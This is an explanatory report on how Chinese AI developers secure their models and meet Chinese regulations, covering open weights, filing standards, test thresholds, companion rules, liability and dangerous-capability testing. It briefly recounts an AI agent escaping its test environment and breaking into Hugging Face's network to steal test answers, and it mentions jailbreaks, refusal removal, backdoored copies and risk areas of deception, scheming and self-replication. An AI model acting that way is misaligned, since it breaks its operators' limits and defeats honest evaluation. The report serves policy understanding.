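# Security practices of Chinese AI developers and their joint commitments

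## What Chinese AI developers have to secure

Chinese AI developers are the companies in China that train large AI models and offer them to the public. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, images and code, and can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Hundreds of millions of people in China use them through apps, and programmers worldwide build on the versions the companies release for free. The companies' security practices are meant to protect their models, users and systems, and range from testing a model before launch to monitoring how people use it afterwards. Chinese law requires some of this work, such as filing, which means registering a public AI service with regulators. The companies have committed to some of it in voluntary pacts they signed together.

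### Platform firms and start-ups

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are platform firms, large internet companies that build AI models and run the apps and cloud services that use them. Alibaba owns the shopping app Taobao and makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and the AI assistant Doubao, and Baidu grew out of a search engine. Together they reach nearly everyone in China who uses a phone. QuestMobile, a Chinese market-research firm, counted 1.282 billion monthly mobile internet users in June 2026. It reported that Tencent's apps reached 1.281 billion people, Alibaba's 1.265 billion, Douyin Group's (part of ByteDance) 1.259 billion and Baidu's 1.101 billion (杨, *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告*, 2026).

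Platform firms can add a model to apps that hundreds of millions of people already use. Alibaba connected Qwen to its map app Amap at the end of 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Amap had 913 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, and Alipay, the payment app of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, had 952 million, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). A weakness in a model that works inside such apps can reveal users' movements or put their money at risk.

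DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are start-ups whose models are their main asset. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which goes by Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. These firms hold far less data about the public than Tencent does, but they also have less money and fewer chips. Caixin reported that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. 杜 and 罗 reported in *AI App月报* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model attracted so many people that the Kimi app's monthly users rose 62% in July 2026, to 42 million, and that on July 19 the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Safety tests also need computing power, so a firm that is short of it has a reason to keep them brief.

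### Downloaded weights and hosted services

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Moonshot's K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so the main security decision about any model is whether to release them.

In a hosted service, the model runs on the developer's own servers, and people reach it through an app, a website or a programming interface. The developer can add guardrails, meaning filters and monitoring that catch dangerous requests. It can also suspend abusive accounts and repair a flaw for every user at once. But it has to protect whatever people type or upload, because all of it passes through the developer's machines, where an intruder may find millions of conversations in one place.

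An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The start-up DeepSeek publishes its main models this way, and the platform firm Alibaba does the same with much of its Qwen family. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers send no data back to the developer, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists these advantages alongside lower cost. But the guardrails on the developer's servers do not come with the download. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse certain requests, though users can remove these refusals too, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains. The developer sees none of this and cannot take the file back. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes "a persistent and irreversible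 risk of misuse".

Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026 and promised to release the weights by November 4, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). It met that deadline, and for the twelve days when the model was only hosted, it could have withdrawn the model if something had gone wrong.

Published weights can spread widely. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, which people downloaded over 3 billion times in six months and turned into more than 300,000 altered versions, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The download figure probably overstates how many people use the models, since one programmer's automated system can fetch the same file hundreds of times. The altered versions matter more for security, because when Alibaba fixes a flaw in a Qwen model, the fix reaches an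 altered version only if whoever made that version applies it.

### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI security, which is protection against attackers, from AI safety, which is the prevention of harm caused by the system itself. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may cover stolen passwords, banned content and AI systems that escape human control without treating them as separate subjects. Translators must choose between "security" and "safety" each time, and they do not always make the same choice.

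Using one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security has some merit, because real failures often involve both. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an AI assistant reads them and deletes its owner's files, the incident is both an attack and a safety failure. But the word's breadth makes it harder for outsiders to judge a company. They may learn that a firm employs several hundred people on *anquan* without knowing whether those people filter political content, guard servers or test whether a new model can help build a weapon.

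### What can go wrong

Thieves can take a model by breaking into the company's servers and copying the weights. They can also get part of its value without breaking in, by asking the hosted service a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The best-known accusations of distillation target Chinese firms. In June 2026, researchers at Graphistry, a company that had tested the hacking skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, suggested that the model might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", two American models. The suggestion remains unproven, and Zhipu did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Distillation works on any hosted model, including Chinese ones. A firm that publishes its weights has little left to steal and should worry more about tampering, because someone can train a hidden behaviour into a copy and post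 it under an official-looking name.

AI developers have to secure their users' data, which can be unusually intimate. Ant Group's health assistant, Afu, quickly reached 15 million monthly users with help from the customer base of Alipay, Ant's payment service, Caixin reported in December 2025. People describe symptoms to such an app that they might not mention to their families. A careless link between Afu and Alipay could connect a user's illness to their legal name and bank account.

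Misuse is harm that a person does with the model's help. In the autumn of 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested this risk using Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 and the web browser Firefox. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update, and a skilled reader can tell from a fix where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build successful attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test and nobody was harmed, but Firefox has more than 200 million users and a petty criminal could afford an attack at that price.

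The last item is unwanted action by agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by browsing, running code or operating apps. In the clearest case so far, which happened outside China in July 2026, an AI model under test found previously unknown flaws, got out of its test environment and broke into another company's live network, with no human attacker directing it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls this the Hugging Face incident. The most extreme form of this danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Ordinary agents can do plenty of damage without any loss of control. Tencent's office agent WorkBuddy, for example, takes orders through WeChat and carries them out on the user's own computer, so a misunderstood instruction can lead to a lost file or a message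 to the wrong client.

### Users and releases

Apps built around an AI assistant had 546 million monthly users in China in September 2026, up from about 300 million a year earlier, according to QuestMobile data in 杨 (2026), *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*. Doubao had 419 million, Alibaba's Qwen app 158 million and DeepSeek 123 million. The average user opened such an app 88 times a month. In addition, 639 million people used AI features inside other apps, though the two groups must overlap heavily. Use of office agents grew about sixfold in a year, and WorkBuddy alone had 32 million users.

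These figures are estimates, and the counting firms disagree. Xsignal put Doubao at 528 million monthly users in June, while QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of the year gave it 382 million, probably in part because Xsignal includes people who use Doubao's website. The overall trend is not in dispute, nor is how quickly a platform company can add users when it spends money on a service. By Xsignal's count, the Qwen app grew from 72 million users in January 2026 to 322 million in February, during a promotion around Chinese New Year, then fell back below 200 million (杜 and 罗, *AI App半年考*, 2026). Monitoring that was adequate for January's users would have had to cover more than four times as many in February.

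Chinese developers release new models in clusters. MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group all published open-weight models between February 12 and 16, 2026 (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). Between April 20 and 26, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi all released or updated a leading model (iResearch, *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报*, 2026). Moonshot released K2.6 that week, K3 in mid-July and K3.1 Pro in late October, which is about one major model every three months. At that pace, a company has to fit training and any testing into about three months.

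Chinese firms release models at an uneven pace. From late July until Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, they released only smaller, cheaper models. The commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that people began to ask whether Chinese AI was finished.

### The distance to the leading models

The strongest models in the world are American and closed, meaning that their developers don't release the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi was 93 days behind, counting from when an earlier Anthropic model reached its score. It had been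 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights, and the gap grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. DeepSeek's R1, which made the company famous in early 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was nearly six months behind in December.

Governments currently worry most about AI's cybersecurity abilities, and the gap looks longer there. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared a week after that analysis. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On three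 new ranges, Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, which makes the gap five months when measured to the publication of Kimi's weights. Neither model got through the hardest range.

It is less certain that the models' cybersecurity skills lag behind their general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Overall it resembled an American model from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it resembled one from February 2026. The measured gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are secret, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they have seen. Estimates for hacking skills, at least, have been fairly close together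 since the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and later measurements fall within the July range.

Whether the gap stays short depends partly on how Chinese firms have kept up. If they relied on distillation, the defences that American companies strengthened in 2026 should hold them back. 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro appeared after those defences were in place, and takes this as evidence that Chinese progress does not depend on copying. This is some evidence, but it comes from only one model, and Moonshot could have gathered material earlier.

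Chinese models trail the leading foreign ones by a few months, so a Chinese developer can treat a foreign company's warning about its newest model as a forecast about its own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security holes by itself, and at first gave it only to a select group of American organisations (Shen 2026). Given a gap of four to seven months, a safety team in Beijing could have predicted in April that a Chinese model would have similar abilities between August and November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available for anyone to download in November.

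Anthropic could respond to its own warning by restricting who used the model. A Chinese firm with a hosted service can do the same, but a firm that intends to publish the weights has to finish its precautions before release. While the next model is still in training, it needs to prepare tests for an ability that its current models do not yet have and decide what result would stop publication. In July, four months before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might come to find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

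## Meeting the legal requirements before launch

China has no comprehensive AI law. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must instead follow several narrower rules, most of them written by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The company must check its training data, test the model's answers, file the service with the CAC and label the model's output. After launch, it must monitor the service for as long as it runs.

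### The rules and their dates

The first legal requirements come from general laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The oldest of these, the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, had no article on AI until legislators revised it on October 28, 2025. The revision took effect on January 1, 2026 and also expanded enforcement, according to Inside Privacy's *China amends cybersecurity law and incident reporting regime*. The new Article 20 directs the government to support AI research and the provision of data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. These tasks fall to the state, so developers' pre-launch duties come from other provisions.

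*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, traces the more specific rules back to March 2022. From then on, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion had to register them and carry out a security assessment. In January 2023, similar duties took effect for "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and other generated media. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that regulators later adapted the algorithm registry for generative AI.

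The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued on July 10, 2023. The April draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars published proposals for softer wording, and large companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for this too. The final version reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

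The numbers are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers an English translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a firm has little to gain by ignoring it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. Their involvement probably made the standard more practical and may also have made it easier to meet.

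Measures issued by ten government bodies on April 2, 2026 require companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The supporting standards were still being prepared that spring.

### Checking the training data

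Before a developer collects data from a source, such as a website or a data supplier, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer must not collect from that source. The phrase covers 29 types of content, from incitement against the state to defamation and copyright infringement. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data, using methods that may combine keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks.

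The developer also has to show where the data came from. It needs a licence for an open dataset, a contract for purchased data, collection records for material it gathered itself, and users' authorisation for anything they typed. It may not collect web pages whose owners have barred automated collection. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) points out that inspectors can demand to know the sources, so these records remain useful after launch.

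The standard is strictest about personal information. Assessors sample at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal details must have the person's consent or another legal basis. A single violation is enough to fail. The check catches careless collection but can miss rarer violations. If one item in 1,000 broke the rule, a sample of 4,000 would miss the problem only about 2% of the time. If one in 10,000 did, the sample would miss it about two times in three, and the training data for a model trained on billions of documents could still include hundreds of thousands of people's details.

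### The security assessment

In the security assessment, testers put questions to the model and judge its answers against a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- eight types of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health
- five commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets or infringing copyright
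- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to someone's health
- two failures of quality, gross inaccuracy and uselessness, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine and finance

The questions come from a bank of at least 2,000. The bank must cover every language and medium the service supports, and the tester must refresh it monthly. Each type of risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. These minimums add up to 850 questions on political content and discrimination and 280 on everything else. The remaining 870 can cover any of the risks.

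Two further banks each contain at least 500 questions. One holds questions that the model should refuse, and the other holds harmless questions that it should answer. The harmless ones include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every political question. An answer that recites the official position would presumably count.

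| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
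| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

Testers judge the model's output before any filter is applied, so a firm cannot rely on its guardrails to pass. This is useful for open-weight models, because the version people download has the same trained behaviour as the one that passed, unless somebody retrains it.

If testers sample 1,000 answers, a pass mark of 90% allows up to 100 of them to be unacceptable. The failure rate in ordinary use would be far lower, because the test questions are designed to provoke unacceptable answers, while most people want help with things like an email or homework. Suppose a service receives 100 million questions a day and one in 1,000 resembles those in the test. A model that barely passed would answer about 10,000 of those 100,000 questions badly each day, before any filtering. The one in 1,000 is only an assumption, but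 even if the share were much smaller, a big service that had passed would need good filters.

A model slightly over the limit can pass by chance. One that would fail 11% of all such questions has about a one-in-six chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000. At 12%, the chance falls to about 3%. A firm can improve its odds by repeating the test with fresh samples, and can improve them more by training its model on similar questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but it makes the final score a less reliable measure of how the model handles questions nobody anticipated.

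The pass mark also applies to the average over all 31 risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only the minimum number on other people's rights, those questions would make up about 70 of the 1,000 in a sample. A model could insult or expose people in its answers to all of them and still pass if it did well on the rest.

### What the tests miss

The assessment covers forbidden content thoroughly, and the checks for personal information in training data are serious. But none of the 31 risks concerns hacking ability or loss of control. A tester might count a request for malicious software under "other content prohibited by laws", but a model that complied would lose the same point whether it wrote a clumsy virus or a working attack on a popular browser. GLM-5.3, which has produced working attacks on Firefox, could in principle still do well on every question in the bank.

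Loss of control is even harder to catch this way. An agent that hides its mistakes or breaks out of a test environment does so over many steps, using tools, and a list of single questions and answers gives it no chance to do either. The standard does require developers to inspect models for backdoors and monitor inputs for attacks, but these measures defend against outsiders.

The filing requirement has another gap because it covers only public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. A model that a company uses only internally is exempt, even if it is more dangerous than the services that must be filed. Publishing weights alone also seems to be exempt, since the standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface.

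State bodies have started to build a broader test. On July 13, 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) invited companies and experts to help create a safety benchmark for AI models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The centre said that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform. The benchmark is meant to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human review with stress tests and fuzzing, in which a program feeds the model many odd or malformed inputs. They will look for invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions).

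This would be a real improvement for robustness, because a model that refuses a plain request may give in to a cleverly worded one. The plan's coverage of dangerous abilities looks much like the standard's. It also has 31 risks in five categories, and the same research centre helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, so the list is probably the same or close to it. Since then, in September 2026, China's AI regulator has drawn attention to loss of control and the biological risks of AI, and the standards committee behind GB/T 45654-2025 has published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Until there are test questions and pass marks for loss of control and biological risks, a firm can meet its obligations without measuring either.

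### Filing and labelling

After completing its assessment, the developer applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. A company that only connects its app to a model someone else has already filed follows a simpler procedure, called registration, which the local office handles alone. By October 31, 2026, the CAC had filed 1,245 services and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals include 133 filings and 224 registrations added in September and October. Three of the new filings were for models that run directly on phones.

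An app already open to the public must show which model it uses, along with the filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page. Anyone can check that number against the CAC's published lists to confirm that the service went through the procedure. The lists don't include test scores, so an outsider can't use them to tell a model that barely passed with 100 bad answers from one that had three.

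The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 required labels on some AI-generated media, and broader measures from the CAC and three other bodies took effect on September 1, 2025. The newer measures require visible or audible labels telling people that AI made the content, as well as hidden labels in the file's data, which a platform's software can read even if someone has cropped out the visible one. This creates work for Tencent and ByteDance both as makers of AI images and as operators of the apps where people post them. Labels depend on cooperation, however, and a fraudster who runs a downloaded model can leave them off.

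China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors as drivers of stricter enforcement in 2026.

### Duties after launch

A filed service must keep meeting the standard. The company must monitor what users type for attacks on the model and repeated attempts to get illegal content, and it must announce in advance that it will suspend people who persist. It needs enough human monitors for the size of the service, a channel for complaints, backups, and an option for users to keep their conversations out of training. It must also update its list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords every week.

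The company has to assess the model again after every important update. This could become the most demanding duty, since Chinese firms release new models often and many adjust them between releases. The standard does not specify which updates are important, and a busy firm has an obvious reason to interpret "important" narrowly. CSET's introduction to the translation says it is "unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures" are, given fierce competition and rapid releases.

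Some enforcement happens after launch. In late 2025, the Shanghai branch of the CAC carried out special enforcement actions to bring generative AI companies into compliance, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

### Withdrawn companions

The clearest example of a rule changing products is the one on AI companions, chatbots that play a friend, lover or relative. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on July 15. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Tutoring programs and office assistants are exempt.

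Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must build separate modes for different age groups. If a user seems to be in danger, for instance of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules also bar companies from training future models on sensitive conversations. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and protections for the elderly among the requirements.

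ByteDance and Alibaba acted before the deadline. ByteDance told Doubao users it would shut down custom AI personas on July 15 and pointed them to a separate companion app, according to ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Alibaba issued a similar notice for its Qwen app, and local media reported that Tencent did the same for Yuanbao. Users had been able to create personas such as a boyfriend, an unlicensed therapist or a copy of a pop star with a few lines of text.

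The rules did not require this much, since adults may still have AI companions. The firms probably decided that checking ages, watching for distress and policing millions of user-made characters was too much trouble inside a general assistant. Moving the feature to a separate app also let ByteDance limit the extra duties to users who had chosen a companion. Few new services seem to have replaced what was removed. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, the CAC listed only one as a human-like interaction service.

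### Liability when something goes wrong

Filing does not settle who pays if a service causes harm. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion on AI disputes, with 24 provisions that guide judges across the country. Under the Opinion, which creates no new law, judges are to apply existing statutes, chiefly the Civil Code, more uniformly.

The main rule is ordinary fault liability, the lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The person who sues generally has to prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault. Chinese law also provides for presumed fault, where the defendant must prove it was not at fault, and liability without fault, but judges can apply these only where a statute says so. To decide whether a company was at fault, judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the company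 did to prevent harm, and whether it could have foreseen and controlled the danger. The court's official commentary holds that more autonomy raises the developer's duty of care, and the standard is stricter for robots, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

In June 2025, a user looking into university admissions got a wrong campus address from a chatbot, which stuck to its answer and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and nobody appealed, according to the lawyer Liang. Under a fault rule, a false answer alone does not make a company liable, and the company does not have to honour whatever its chatbot promises.

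A provider may be liable for harm if it receives proper notice that its service is producing content that violates a person's rights, such as a fake video with their face, and does not act promptly. Users who deliberately get a model to produce such content may also be liable. In copyright cases, judges can order a developer to hand over evidence about its training data. The court left open whether AI-made work can have copyright and whether developers may train on protected works without permission.

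Under the Opinion, the paperwork before launch could also matter in court. Zhao expects that a company's data handling, safeguards and records could influence a judge's view of its fault. A firm that tested only for what the standard lists might struggle to defend itself if its agent broke into a customer's network. A judge would consider whether the firm could have foreseen the danger, which was well known by 2026. The victim would also find it hard to prove fault, because most of the evidence would be on the company's servers.

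### The dispute over rigid rules

Some companies warn that rigid rules impede innovation, and the measures on AI companions revived that complaint. Regulators reply that human-like services had grown quickly and brought security risks and emotional dependence. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a CAC official who presents the measures as a way to promote the sound development of these services. There is evidence of the danger outside China, where families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over chatbots they blame for suicides.

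The state accepts part of the companies' argument. The CAC softened its 2023 draft after they objected. It did the same with the companion rules, whose draft had required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive AI law because it would be too inflexible for such a fast-moving technology. The Supreme People's Court said it chose fault liability for a similar reason, hoping to avoid discouraging innovation at an early stage. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, wrote an essay titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

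The argument looks weak as a complaint about filing. Chinese firms have still released models in quick succession, and the CAC completed about two filings a day in September and October. But that count leaves out services that companies delayed or abandoned, and compliance costs are harder for a small firm to bear than for Alibaba. The argument is stronger for AI companions, where a popular feature disappeared from the country's largest AI app. ByteDance had another app to send its users to, but a start-up whose only product is a companion has to build the age checks and crisis procedures or close.

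## Testing for dangerous abilities and limiting them

A Chinese firm can complete its filing without finding out whether its model could break into a network or help someone make a dangerous virus. Firms that want to know must run further tests and decide what to do about a bad result. Between October and December 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax each announced a new flagship model that it had deliberately made less useful to hackers.

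### Measuring hacking ability

The simplest test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge, a small program or website with a planted weakness and a secret string of text behind it. A model passes if it produces the string, so nobody has to judge its answer. But a model can do well on these challenges and still fail to navigate a company's network, so testers also build simulated networks of many machines. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs used both kinds of test on two models in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025).

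Other tests use real software. ExploitGym, which researchers at four American and German institutions published in May 2026, has 898 cases drawn from programs such as the Linux kernel. In each case, a model is given a reported flaw and must build a working attack. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 cases, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and every other model solved fewer than 15. Because the gap is so wide, a developer whose current model solves ten cases can't assume that its next one will solve only fifteen.

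Such scores often count one attempt per task, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 2% chance per attempt would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, the real figure would be lower, but still far above 2%.

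Results also depend on the software around the model. Tencent (2026) tested Atuin, a team of cooperating agents from its Xuanwu security lab, on CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce known software flaws. Running on Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, an American programming tool, a difference of about 230 tasks. If a firm had set its danger limit at 75%, GLM-5.1 would have exceeded it only in Tencent's test. A developer therefore has to test with the best tools an attacker might build, including tools that do not exist yet, or treat its own score as a minimum.

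Testing an open-weight model for dangerous abilities also requires switching off its guardrails, since people who download the weights can run the model without them. This makes the test risky. OpenAI had turned off these protections before its model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Any firm that tests a strong model's hacking ability needs to do so on a well-isolated network.

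### Measuring biological ability

Testers use safe substitutes to assess whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because letting someone make one would be irresponsible. They may give the model exam questions about laboratory technique, ask it why an experiment failed, or have beginners attempt a harmless procedure with and without its help. Trials with beginners come closest to measuring how much the model would help in practice, but they are slow and expensive, which is a problem for a firm that releases a major model every three months.

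OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 show how far the substitute tests have developed. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 experiments whose results seven academics had not yet published, so the model cannot have memorised the outcomes. In another, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan a check of the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A model that fails such tests probably can't guide a weapons project, but a pass doesn't show whether the model could be useful to a drug company, a terrorist or both. Chance also has a large effect on the score in the first test because it includes only 21 experiments.

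### Red lines and warning levels

A test score is more useful if the developer decided beforehand what score would be too high. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the most developed Chinese attempt to set such limits. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes it with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The first version appeared in July 2025, and it has since reached version 2.0.

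For each danger, the original framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a company can release its model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it needs stronger protections and should control how people use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend deployment, development or both.

To place a model, an assessor looks at where people will use it, who might cause harm with it and what ability would make the harm possible. A model that can write a working attack is a greater danger if criminals can download it than if one hospital uses it on a closed network. The laboratory's tests cover seven areas:

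- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical harm
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming by the model
- uncontrolled AI research, in which models improve AI without adequate oversight
- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI systems

In the laboratory's 2025 tests, no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most crossed it for persuasion. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, which gives a company little help in deciding whether to release a model. Newer models had worse safety scores than older ones on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

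The laboratory's principle, which it calls the AI-45° Law, is that safety should improve as fast as ability, like a line rising at 45 degrees. This is hard to apply because safety and ability have no common unit. Nobody knows, for example, how much refusal training makes up for a ten-point rise in hacking skill. The framework is also voluntary, and firms can choose their own risk categories. DeepSeek's new risk policy covers four: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

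### ByteDance's safety unit

Someone inside an AI company has to run the tests and argue for a delay if the results are bad. On October 13, 2026, the Chinese news outlet The Paper reported that ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, was setting up a department for this, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. "Alignment" means making a model behave as people intend, and "preparedness" means getting ready for dangerous abilities before they appear. The Paper described the department as the first of its kind at a leading Chinese AI laboratory.

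The new department at ByteDance's Seed has tasks that include writing specifications for how models should behave, building safety assessments, training models to be safe, adding protections and monitoring risks. It will spend more on agent safety and on preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An internal email also included a promise of more cooperation with outside researchers and evaluators, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*.

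Because the unit is inside Seed, its staff can test a model while colleagues are still training it and can still remove material or change the training. But they work for the organisation that wants to launch the model, and Yicai Global's account of the email mentions no power to stop a release. If the unit has none, a bad result reported a week before launch will affect the release only if Seed's leaders act on it.

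### Three ways to limit an ability

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Software searches billions of documents for suspicious terms, a small model classifies the flagged documents, and the developer discards those classified as dangerous. Filtering takes little computing power compared with training. The bigger drawback is that the developer must choose what to exclude months before it can test the finished model, and correcting a bad choice may mean training again. The filter also removes some useful material and misses some harmful material.

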